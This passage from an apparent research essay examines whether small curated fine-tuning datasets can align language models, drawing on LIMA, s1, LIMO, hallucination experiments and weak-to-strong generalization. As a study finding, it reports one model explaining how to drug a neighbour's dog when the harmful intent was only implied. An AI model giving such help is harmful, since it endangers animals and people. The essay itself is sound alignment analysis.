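On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 30-problem competition for strong high-school students, the original model solved 8 problems (26.7%) and the fine-tuned model solved 15 (50.0%). The fine-tuned model's score rose to 56.7% with budget forcing, in which the researchers stopped the model from finishing and added the word "Wait", so that it kept reasoning and often corrected itself. On a set of PhD-level science questions, the fine-tuned model with budget forcing scored 59.6%, against 49.0% for the original.

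Choosing the questions well mattered a great deal. Datasets of the same size picked at random, only for length, or only for variety gave much worse results on AIME. Training on all 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000. But 1,000 examples probably didn't bring out the model's full ability. A DeepSeek model of the same size, fine-tuned on 800,000 worked solutions from a different source, scored 72.6% on AIME.

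In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) started from tens of millions of problems, kept 817 that even strong reasoning models often failed, and paired them with carefully chosen solutions. Their fine-tuned model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, another set of competition problems. Earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. They concluded that a few good demonstrations can bring out sophisticated reasoning if the model has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and enough room to reason at length. They suggested that this might hold for any reasoning ability, however complex.

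That last suggestion goes well beyond the evidence. The LIMO paper covers only problems with verifiable answers, and every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999. With an answer key, even hard problems like these are trivial to evaluate. Much of the curation also depended on the key, because a researcher can't discard the problems that a model already solves without knowing which of its answers are right.

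Later work only partly supports this picture. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) interprets the 1,000-example result as showing that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained model. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of what alignment changes is superficial but argues that reasoning may be less so. Supervised fine-tuning may not be the best use of a small dataset. *LIMR* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat the same training on all 8,523, and that this approach can work particularly well for smaller models with little data.

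Longer reasoning doesn't seem to make up for missing facts, either. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) covers 14 reasoning models, some of which were prompted with the same repeated "Wait", though the s1 model was not among them.

### Four conditions

The successful projects had four things in common:

1. People could produce good outputs for the task, or at least recognise them.
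2. The errors left in the dataset were not systematic.
3. What the model learned from the examples carried over, as intended, to the tasks of use.
4. People could check the result and amend the dataset where the model fell short.

The list generalises from a handful of experiments, and some of the conditions that successes have relied on so far may not be necessary.

**Producing or recognising good outputs.** PALMS needed a professional writer because the first attempt failed. One of the two researchers had written the examples herself, and the model's answers were about as weak as hers and seemed more biased. Zhou and colleagues used readers' votes to find good answers on Stack Exchange, where they thought the community kept standards high. They took only questions from a general question forum on Reddit, because witty and sarcastic answers often get the most votes there. They could make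 this sensible choice only because they could see for themselves which site's top answers were good. In a field where the most popular answer is a plausible mistake, filtering by votes would fill the dataset with such mistakes.

**Errors that are not systematic.** A dataset can contain many errors. An automated grader marked only 53.6% of the solutions in the s1 dataset correct, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a second version, s1.1, which they later built with solutions from DeepSeek-R1. The grader marked 63.0% of those correct, and the resulting model was better.

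The many wrong solutions most likely did so little harm because their mistakes had little in common. A model can't learn a general lesson from an algebra slip in one solution and a miscount in another, but nearly all the solutions share the habit of working step by step and checking. LIMA used the same effect by giving its answers a uniform tone, which improved the model. It also found that as few as six examples could determine whether the model could write texts with a complex structure.

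If small datasets work because fine-tuning picks up whatever the examples share, the model could just as efficiently learn a mistake that all the curators make. This should worry anyone curating data for a task that is hard to evaluate.

No dataset of this size can cover every use, so what the model learns has to carry over to new prompts as intended. In PALMS, ratings rose even though 34 of the 40 test questions had no close counterpart among the training examples. LIMA examined answers to 20 prompts unlike anything in its dataset, such as a request for a stand-up routine, and found 45% excellent and 20% failures. These rates are close to the model's overall results, although 20 prompts are too few to conclude much.

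The same model also shows how generalisation can go wrong. Its dataset included 13 examples of fully or partly refusing a harmful request, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. It did worse when the harmful intention was only implied. When asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog without it looking suspicious, it suggested a medicine and explained how to give it. The curators had meant to teach the model to avoid helping with harm, but it had learned something closer to recognising requests that sound harmful. The imitation models of Gudibande and colleagues also generalised, but what they carried over to every subject was ChatGPT's tone.

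LIMA's failures in conversation could be fixed because people noticed them. The model's fine-tuning data contained no conversations, and in 6 of 10 live conversations it stopped following the user within three exchanges. Adding 30 example dialogues to the data raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and reduced failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46.

Even choosing when to stop training took human judgement. Zhou and colleagues found that the usual automatic measure, how well the model predicts answers it hasn't seen, got worse as the model's own answers improved. They therefore chose between versions of the model by hand, using 50 prompts they had set aside. If they had judged those answers poorly, they would have kept the wrong version.

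### How hard-to-evaluate tasks can break them

*MetaAI* mentions that, if the superficial alignment hypothesis is true, someone could build an AI alignment researcher by pretraining a model on the internet and then fine-tuning it on a curated set of good alignment research. A team that tried this might want the model to judge whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe.

The team first needs examples of sound judgements. It has papers that experts admire, but if the experts share a false assumption, as the physicists who believed in the aether did, that assumption appears across the dataset, like the uniform tone in LIMA, and the model may learn to rely on it. To be safer, the team could restrict the dataset to older, simpler cases whose right verdicts are now known. It then has to hope that the model learned to weigh evidence rather than to imitate how careful researchers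 write, and that this skill extends to systems unlike any in the examples. Finally, the team reads the model's verdicts on new systems. They look thorough and agree with the experts, but this would be true even if the experts were wrong.

Curated datasets have done well where the four conditions held. On a hard-to-evaluate task, the evaluators' systematic errors can break each of these conditions. The successes so far are therefore not strong evidence that a curated dataset will be enough for such a task.

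The conditions are also likely to fail together. The same people, or people with the same beliefs, usually write the examples and test the model, so the testers are likely to miss the same errors as the writers. In PALMS, Solaiman and Dennison wrote the positions, the outlines and the test questions, and they instructed the raters to score answers against the positions. If their position on health had endorsed a worthless remedy, the writer would have recommended it and the model would have learned to do so. The raters would then have given the model's answers high marks for matching the position, so the final scores would have looked much as they did.

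The conclusion is that curated data *may not suffice*, which is a weaker claim than that it *cannot work*. When one of the conditions fails, there is less reason to expect a well-aligned model, but the model may still turn out well. The curators' errors may be too inconsistent for the model to learn, or experts with better tools may be able to judge a task that other people cannot. A model might also learn good judgement from easy cases and apply it correctly to hard ones. If the superficial alignment hypothesis is right and the data only selects among behaviours learned in pretraining, a somewhat flawed dataset might be enough to select the right one. Experiments are needed to find out whether any of this happens.

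## Imitation and the level of the demonstrators

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the outputs in a dataset, so the model's performance depends heavily on the quality of those outputs. If curators write every example themselves, imitation alone gives little reason to expect the model to outperform them. Curators can improve the dataset by collecting many attempts and keeping the best, but only if they can tell which are best.

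### What the training objective favours

A fine-tuning dataset pairs *N* prompts *x* with outputs *y*. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the dataset:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the output in the dataset, given the prompt. The loss is low when the model assigns high probability to the curators' outputs. The formula doesn't measure whether an output is good, so the curators' choices are the only source of information about quality. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this a behaviourist approach, because the model copies what people consider desirable without anyone specifying what makes it desirable.

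Now suppose the dataset grows without limit, and let *q*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the curators supply output *y* for prompt *x*. The average loss on that prompt approaches

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(q \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

The first term, the entropy of *q*, measures how varied the curators' outputs are and does not depend on the model. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the curators'. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A model with enough capacity therefore reaches the lowest possible loss by producing each output as often as the curators do. Chaudhari and colleagues derive this for pretraining, and the same steps apply to fine-tuning.

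Suppose curators recommend rest in 70% of their answers to a question about a symptom and a scan in the other 30%, and that the scan is the right advice. A model that reproduces the 70/30 split has a loss of 0.61. A more medically accurate model that recommends the scan 95% of the time has a loss of 2.11, so training will push it towards the curators' split and make its advice worse.

This result describes an ideal limit, and real fine-tuning often stays far from it. Training moves a model toward the minimum of the loss, but a small dataset may not move it very far. About half the worked solutions in the first s1 dataset were wrong, yet training on them still made the model much better at mathematics. Developers can also have a model always give its most probable answer, which beats a typical demonstrator when the demonstrators' errors are independent and cancel out. In *Imitation Learning*,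 Liu cautiously writes that this kind of training "cannot reliably improve beyond the demonstrator".

Imitation can also leave a model below the level of its demonstrators. During training the model continues the curators' text, but in use it continues its own. An early mistake can put it in a situation that no example covers, where it is more likely to make another. *Why do we need RLHF?* cites a classic result that such errors can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the task's length, so doubling the length could quadruple the errors. The post adds that language models may suffer less from this than robots do, because they can sometimes correct themselves.

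### Choosing better outputs than people usually write

Suppose a writer or a model produces an excellent answer to a hard question 5% of the time. Fine-tuning on unselected attempts would, in the limit, give a model that is also excellent 5% of the time. A curator who collects 20 independent attempts has a much better chance of getting at least one excellent answer:

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

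If each attempt has a 5% chance of being excellent, a perfect judge choosing from 20 attempts finds an excellent answer about 64% of the time. A judge who can't tell which attempts are excellent finds one only 5% of the time, because picking at random is no better than taking the first attempt.

Training on the perfect judge's choices could raise the model's share of excellent answers to about 64%. The curator could then draw new sets of 20 attempts from the improved model, and nearly every set would contain an excellent answer. With a judge who can't tell which answers are excellent, the model would stay at 5% no matter how many times the procedure was repeated.

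Most judges are somewhere in between. Suppose a judge looks at each attempt separately, approving excellent answers with probability *a* and other answers with probability *b*. If a share *r* of the attempts is excellent, the share of excellent answers among the approved ones is

$$\frac{a\,r}{a\,r + b\,(1-r)}$$

With *r* at 5%, this gives the following results.

| Judge | Approves excellent answers | Approves other answers | Excellent share of the dataset |
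|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Right four times in five | 80% | 20% | 17% |
| Cannot tell | 50% | 50% | 5% |
| Somewhat prefers the other answers | 40% | 60% | 3% |

The perfect judge reaches 100% here by leaving out prompts that have no excellent answer. The imperfect judge is right four times in five, but excellent answers are so rare that most of what it approves is still ordinary. With 90 attempts, the perfect judge would find an excellent answer for 99% of prompts instead of 64%, but the share of excellent answers among those the imperfect judge approves would remain 17%, because the number of ordinary answers that pass grows at the same rate. A judge who somewhat prefers ordinary answers does worse than no selection.

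A dataset can exceed the ability of its writers, but only as far as someone can recognise the better output. Where recognition is easy, the improvement can be very large. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player, and it needed only the rules of Go to determine who had won each game. RLHF also depends on someone recognising the better output.

A good output also has to appear among the attempts. For some questions in the *Inside-Out* experiments, the right answer never appeared in 1,000 attempts, so even a perfect judge could not have chosen it.

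### Conditioning on scores and filtering a model's own text

Steiner proposed training a model on advice paired with scores, and then asking it for advice with a high score. The loss again shows what this can achieve. With enough data, a model that sees the score *s* in its prompt learns the distribution of outputs that received that score:

$$q(y \mid x, s) = \frac{q(y \mid x)\,P(s \mid x, y)}{P(s \mid x)}$$

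The term *P*(*s* | *x*, *y*) is the probability that the raters give output *y* the score *s*. Asking the model for the top score therefore has the same effect as selecting the outputs those raters scored highest. If 5% of the advice is excellent and the raters give top marks to exactly that 5%, the model will always give excellent advice when asked for the top score. If they give top marks to 80% of the excellent advice and 20% of the rest, 17% of the model's advice will be excellent, as in the table. If they can't tell excellent advice from the rest, the share stays at 5%, so putting a high score in the prompt doesn't improve the advice.

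Steiner also hoped that a user could ask for a score slightly above the best in the dataset. The formula cannot be used to predict what the model would do then, because no example has such a score and the model's response to one does not affect the loss.

Filtering text that a model wrote works in a similar way. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 3,468 prompts and answers written by contributors to a crowd-sourced project. One version replaced the human answers to factual questions with the model's own answers. In another, an automated system first split the model's answers into single claims, searched Wikipedia for evidence and dropped every unsupported claim. A second step rewrote the remaining claims into a fluent answer.

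The fine-tuned models then answered questions about 500 subjects, including people and places, and their claims were checked against Google search results. The model trained on human answers got 76.6% of its claims right, compared with 73.0% for the model trained on unfiltered model answers and 80.1% for the one trained on filtered model answers. On a related measure that averages over answers, the models trained on human answers and on unfiltered model answers both scored 74.4%, and the one trained on filtered model answers scored 78.3%.

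So the small gain came from the filter, since replacing human text with the model's own did not help by itself. The filter worked because Wikipedia already contained the correct facts. For a task with no such reference, a developer would need a person or another model to judge the claims, and the result would again depend on how accurate those judgments were.

### When demonstrators and models know different things

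Fine-tuning can also go wrong when every output in the dataset is good, because the model is trained to imitate people who know different things from what it knows.

In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described fine-tuning as teaching a model how to use the facts it acquired in pretraining. Suppose a dataset contains a question about the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, along with the answer, *Solo*. If the model acquired facts about the film in pretraining, it learns to answer questions using the facts it has. If it didn't, it learns to produce an answer anyway, and it may then make up answers to other questions, which are called hallucinations. The people writing the dataset can't easily prevent this because they don't know which facts the model has.

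Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument at greater length. A model trained on an answer it doesn't know might just memorise it, which is harmless but of little use, since no dataset can contain every question. Generalising from such examples would be harmful, because the model would learn to state things it doesn't know.

The same thing happens when demonstrators have seen something that the model has not. Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, described this two years before Schulman's talk. Let *h* be the information that the demonstrator had and the prompt lacks. The best imitation available to the model is

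$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, h)$$

The model in effect guesses *h* and then writes as confidently as someone who had seen it. A doctor who has read a patient's blood test will give firm advice based on the result. If the test isn't in the prompt, the model learns to give equally firm advice based on a result it has in effect invented. Gao's main worry was that this "fails silently", meaning that if curators forget to supply something, the model won't ask for it.

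A model that knows more than its demonstrators has the opposite problem, because it learns not to use some of what it knows. In one of Gao's examples, a model that is better at mental arithmetic than the people it imitates will still use a calculator as often as they did. Goldberg pointed out that a model trained to copy a GPT model's answers may learn to say "I don't know" wherever the GPT model did, including on questions it could have answered. Similarly, doctors writing examples may never mention a rare drug interaction because they haven't heard of it. The model then learns to leave the interaction out, even if its pretraining data described it many times.

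Gao considered withholding generally less dangerous than guessing, though it might lead people to underestimate a model. For a hard-to-evaluate task, however, withholding may be the bigger problem. Fine-tuning there is meant to get the model's best answer, and an evaluator who has never heard of the interaction will not notice that the answer omits it.

Goldberg concluded that supervised training teaches models to lie and that developers need reinforcement learning to prevent it. One reader objected that supervised fine-tuning had reduced made-up information more than RLHF had in OpenAI's InstructGPT results. But those results came from tasks where the answer had to stick to a supplied text, and Goldberg had limited his argument to questions that the model must answer from memory. Another reader raised a stronger objection, that if fine-tuning updates the whole network, the model may learn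 the new fact, which would remove the mismatch.

### Experiments on adding new facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a fine-tuning dataset contains facts that are new to the model. They used Google's PaLM 2-S and short questions from a public database, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt. They labelled a fact Known if the model answered correctly at least once and Unknown otherwise.

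They then built datasets of equal size with different proportions of Unknown facts, fine-tuned the model on each, and tested it on separate questions. Every answer in the datasets was correct.

The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the Known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the point of best performance, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the Known facts and few of the Unknown ones, and the Unknown facts had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned all the facts, but it answered other questions less accurately. With only Unknown facts in the dataset, accuracy on the test questions was 37.5% at the early stop and 25.8% after 50 passes. On the questions that the original model had answered most reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

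A simple linear model fitted the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{K}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{U}}{N}$$

Here *N* is the size of the dataset, and *N*<sub>K</sub> and *N*<sub>U</sub> are the numbers of Known and Unknown facts the model has learned. Each learned Unknown fact hurt performance about as much as each learned Known fact helped it. The effects were smaller but in the same direction on types of question absent from the dataset, with coefficients of 3.2 for Known facts and −3.0 for Unknown facts. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places could thus make the model worse at answering questions about founders.

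Leaving out the Unknown facts prevented most of the damage. The best dataset was made up of facts that the model got right only some of the time. It gave an accuracy of 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for facts the model knew perfectly. Curators who want the best result would therefore need to know quite precisely what the model knows, and Gekhman and colleagues used more than 15 million model answers to find that out.

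They also replaced the answers to Unknown questions with "I don't know" in a dataset where half the facts were Unknown. The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions but got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. That is about 36 correct answers per 100 questions instead of 43. Some of the seven lost answers may have been lucky guesses, but the model probably also learned to say "I don't know" to some questions it could have answered correctly without guessing.

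These results came from one model answering short questions, and Gekhman and colleagues left open whether they would carry over to long answers. More recent work has confirmed the effect in other models and changed the explanation. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, ran a similar experiment on open models from the Qwen and Llama families. They fine-tuned the models on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 new ones, then tested them on other facts the models had known before fine-tuning. In the smallest model, accuracy on these other facts peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. It did not fall when the dataset contained only known facts.

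Schulman's account predicts this kind of damage whatever the new facts are about, because the model is learning a habit of answering without knowing. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues invented facts about places with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and places named with random strings of characters. Learning facts about the realistically named places made the model forget real facts, and it forgot more as it learned more of them. Learning facts about the randomly named places, even a million of them, caused almost no forgetting. They concluded that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things. When they kept the model's outputs close to those of a version saved early in training, it lost only about 2 points and still learned the new facts.

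That is good evidence against Schulman's account as the main explanation of forgetting. But Kaplan and colleagues counted only wrong answers to questions the model used to get right, while Schulman was also concerned with questions it never knew the answer to. For that second kind, Gekhman and colleagues cite Kang and others, who found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers to unfamiliar questions in its dataset. If those answers were confident, the model will tend to be confident too. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a further effect, in which newly learned answers become more probable even where they are irrelevant. Guessing and this interference may well both occur.

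Becker and colleagues also tested whether curators could fit longer answers to a model's knowledge. A helper model split the human-written answers into claims and wrote five questions about each factual claim, and the original model answered each question twice. The helper then removed any claim that the original model could not recall consistently. Qwen3-4B consistently recalled 79.4% of the factual claims, so most of the text stayed in the dataset.

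The share of correct claims in the fine-tuned model's answers rose from 76.6% to 84.2%. For short biographies, it rose from 36.0% to 56.2%. However, the model refused to write 252 of the 500 biographies, compared with 4 before fine-tuning, and the total number of correct claims in the biographies fell by about half. Most of the refusals were for people the model would otherwise have made things up about, which is an improvement. But the method removes guesses by making the model more cautious, and the model sometimes refused to answer questions about well-known subjects.

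### Hiring better experts

If the model can only be as good as its demonstrators, developers can hire better ones. This often works, as it did when PALMS used a professional writer. Similarly, a clinician will usually write better medical advice than a crowd worker.

Good experts can also do much better than their everyday work. They can spend a week on one example, consulting colleagues, running tests and looking things up, and the model may learn to produce similar work in seconds. This is affordable for a large developer when the dataset is small. A thousand examples at one working day each take about four years of one person's work. So the level that imitation can reach is closer to a well-resourced team's best work than to one contractor's hurried work, and that is enough for a great many tasks.

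However, better experts can widen the gap between what the demonstrators know and what the model knows. They put more facts into their answers that the model has never seen, and such facts caused the damage in the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues. The experts' extra time and information can also make the model overconfident. An expert who has seen a biopsy result or knows how a case turned out will write a confident diagnosis, and the model will learn to be as confident without the biopsy. Curators can reduce these problems by putting the evidence in the prompt, writing out the reasoning and leaving out facts that the model can't recall, but an expert's reasons are often hard to put into words. Even correct answers don't guarantee a truthful model. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the standard training objectives would produce some errors even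 if the training text contained none.

Hiring experts also assumes that the developer can identify them. For many tasks, the developer can check track records, such as how often a surgeon's patients recover or a forecaster's predictions come true. Nobody has a track record of correctly judging whether AI systems more capable than today's are safe to deploy. A developer could hire people with impressive publications, but would be relying on other researchers' opinions of them, which are less reliable when the whole field might be wrong.

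The approach stops working when no expert can do the task or recognise when someone else has done it. If experts can only recognise success, the developer can still select from many attempts, as with a proof that nobody could find but a proof assistant can check. If they can't do even that, paying them more or giving them more time may produce longer and more careful answers, but nobody can tell whether they are better.

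More tasks may become like this as models improve. In his 2023 talk, Schulman already said that "it's getting really hard for labelers to keep up with the models". Once a model is better than the best available expert, that expert's demonstrations can make it worse, because fine-tuning trains it to give the expert's answer instead of its own better one. The damage may be slight if the dataset is small, and the expert may still teach it useful things about tone or what users need.

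A dataset of health advice written by good doctors can probably get a model to advise as well as they do, which would satisfy Steiner but not Cotra. If the model has learned a pattern from thousands of case reports that no doctor has compared, the doctors' examples will not show it how to use that pattern, and the doctors reviewing its answers may mark down those that try to use it.

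## Errors that the curators cannot see

Careful curators still make mistakes, but a dataset can work well despite many of them, as the first s1 dataset did. The harm from a given number of errors depends largely on whether they form a pattern that a model can learn.

### Two datasets that are each 20% wrong

Suppose two teams each answer 10,000 yes-or-no questions about health, and each team gets 8,000 right. The first team makes careless mistakes scattered across all the questions. The second team learned from a textbook with a faulty table of children's doses, so it gets all 2,000 questions about those doses wrong and everything else right.

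The first team's mistakes can't be predicted from the questions. A model fine-tuned on that team's answers sees the right answer about 80% of the time on every subject, so it does best on new questions by giving the right answer a probability of 0.8. If it then always gives its most probable answer, it will be right almost every time, provided it has seen enough examples on each subject. The second team's wrong answers all follow from one table. A model fine-tuned on them can learn that table, and will then give the wrong doses as confidently as it gives right answers elsewhere.

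Each team now tests its model on new questions and marks the results against its own answers.

| | Scattered slips | One shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in the dataset | 80% | 80% |
| Correct answers from the model | close to 100% | 80% |
| Model's answers that match the team's | about 80% | close to 100% |

The first model loses marks wherever its team made mistakes, and the second appears perfect. A company comparing the two scores would choose the worse model. Another 100,000 answers from the same teams would only make the company more confident in that choice.

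Real teams make both kinds of mistake, and a shared mistake can become the model's most probable answer even if most curators don't make it. On a question with many possible answers, 30% of curators might give the right one, 40% might give the same wrong one, and the rest might give various other wrong answers.

The example assumes that the model has no prior knowledge and fits the dataset closely. A pretrained model may have learned the correct doses from medical texts, and a short round of fine-tuning may not override what it learned. Experiments could test whether this happens.

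### Chess models that outplay the people they copy

Averaging out mistakes can make a model better than every person it learned from, as Zhang, Zhu and colleagues showed in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained small models on games drawn from about a billion that people had played on the chess site Lichess. The training text listed only each game's moves, without the rules of chess or the players' ratings. One model was trained on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish to determine its own rating.

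The outcome depended on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable move. At a temperature near zero, where a model nearly always plays that move, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that such a gain requires a low temperature, at least in a simplified setting where each example is equally likely to come from any of *k* experts. With unlimited data, the model learns the average of the experts' behaviour. If it samples from that average, its expected score is the average of theirs:

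$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

Here *f*<sub>i</sub> describes how expert *i* answers, *f̄* is the average of all the experts, and *R* is the expected score. The average can't score higher than the best expert. Lowering the temperature removes this limit, because choosing the most probable answer amounts to a vote among the experts.

A vote works well if the experts' mistakes differ. Suppose five doctors each know one of five fields perfectly and pick at random among four possible answers in the other fields. Each doctor alone scores 40%. Averaged over the doctors, the right answer to any question has a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.2, so a model that gives the most probable answer scores 100%. Now suppose instead that the doctors who don't know a question's field all choose the same wrong answer. Each doctor scores 20%, and the model scores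 zero because that wrong answer has a probability of 0.8 on every question.

The chess results fit this account. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by much more in a few positions, as we would expect if it were avoiding occasional blunders. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data lacked variety, and they found less varied moves among these players in the positions common enough to compare. They propose that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes random errors.

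These were real human mistakes, which makes the experiment unusually relevant to curated data. But it used a vast number of games from a very large number of players, an advantage most curators lack. Ten specialists who trained in the same tradition and write a thousand examples between them will probably make less varied mistakes. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not.

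Language models can learn mistakes that many people share. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They used the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model gives because its training text makes them probable. The largest models they tested were generally the least truthful, presumably because they were better at predicting human text, including its misconceptions. Those models are outdated, but the idea still matters because a curator who shares a misconception will approve the false answer that the model already tends to give.

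### Training strong models on a weaker model's labels

The most direct experiment on faulty training data comes from a team at OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise models far more capable than themselves. Since no such models existed, they let a small model play the part of the human. The procedure has three steps:

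1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, where a label is the answer attached to an example. Then have it label new examples, which it will partly get wrong. This model is the weak supervisor.
2. Fine-tune a much larger model, the strong student, on those faulty labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Its score is the strong ceiling.

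If the student only imitated, it would score no better than its supervisor. If it used the faulty labels merely as a hint about which task to do, it might come close to the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) measures where between the two it ends up:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, report figures that show how this works. Their supervisor was GPT-2, which judged 64.7% of answers to a set of science questions correctly. A model with 14 billion parameters reached 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on correct ones. The PGR is therefore

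$$\frac{77.9 - 64.7}{93.4 - 64.7} = \frac{13.2}{28.7} \approx 0.46$$

The student made far fewer mistakes than its supervisor, but it still made more than three times as many as the same model trained on correct labels.

Burns and colleagues used versions of GPT-4 in many sizes, the largest pretrained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. Students nearly always outperformed their supervisors, but the margin varied greatly between tasks.

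- **Language tasks.** On 22 standard datasets, covering subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, students recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors. The largest students often recovered more than half.
- **Chess puzzles.** The student had to find the best move. It recovered almost nothing from the weakest supervisors, but sometimes more than 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less.
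- **Reward modelling.** The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. It usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

Reward modelling is the task most like a curator's work, so the poor result there matters most for curated data. Even the ceiling is doubtful for this task, because the "correct" labels were the preferences of human raters. A model that matched them perfectly would also have matched any mistakes the raters shared.

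Burns and colleagues got better results on chess by training in several small steps instead of one big one. The smallest model trained a slightly larger one, which then labelled the data for the next, and so on. This helped a little on the language tasks and made no difference to reward modelling. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to reproduce all the chatbot answers without telling it which ones people had preferred, and this raised the PGR by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

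The biggest gain came from an auxiliary confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own firm opinions. For a question whose answer is yes or no, Lang and colleagues write the loss as

$$L = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\, f_w(x) + \alpha\, \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, the usual measure of how badly a predicted probability fits its target. The student gives "yes" a probability of *f*(*x*), and the supervisor gives it *f*<sub>w</sub>(*x*). *f̂*<sub>t</sub>(*x*) is 1 if *f*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. The weight α is usually 0.5.

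Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.9, and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary training would pull the student towards 0.3, and therefore towards "no". With the confidence loss, the target becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so the student can keep its answer. On the language tasks, this loss raised the typical PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and the largest student.

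This is an impressive improvement for such a simple method, but the loss doesn't check whether the student is right. The method helps when the student's prediction is better than the label, as it usually was in these tests. If a model has learned a popular misconception from the web and the curators share it, the label and the model's prediction will both give the same wrong answer.

### How far students copy mistakes

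Burns and colleagues found clear signs that students learn their supervisors' errors. With ordinary fine-tuning, students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have reproduced some of the mistakes. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell, sometimes well before the end of its first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR on language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires the correct labels. Choosing it by agreement with the supervisor's labels gave only about a third of that gain.

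In theory, the copying gets worse with more data. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* that, for a broad family of loss functions, a student that has unlimited data and fits the weak labels perfectly performs only as well as its supervisor. Students do better in practice partly because they train briefly on limited data. A small curated dataset has the same advantage, although *LIMA* and PALMS suggest that even a small dataset can firmly teach whatever its examples share.

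Larger students copied fewer of the errors than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that the mistakes of smaller pretrained models may be hard for larger ones to reproduce. These mistakes may follow no rule that a larger model would readily learn, in which case fitting them would be much like fitting random noise.

The researchers tested how much the kind of error in the labels mattered. In one experiment, they trained a supervisor on only part of the information inside a network and gave the student all of it, so the student could reproduce the supervisor's judgements exactly. The student barely improved on its supervisor. When the researchers instead flipped correct labels at random until they were as inaccurate as the supervisor's, the student did far better than its labels. When they added random errors to the supervisor's labels,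 the student's accuracy came close to that of the original supervisor, so training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

They then made copying as easy as possible by adding to every question a sentence that stated the supervisor's verdict. On average, the PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from around 0.8 to 0.05. The supervisors had made the same mistakes as before, and the only difference was that those mistakes were now easier to predict.

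These tests are artificial, but together they quite strongly support the arithmetic of the two health datasets. They also mean that a label's average accuracy is a poor predictor of what a model will learn from it.

### Why human mistakes may be easier to copy

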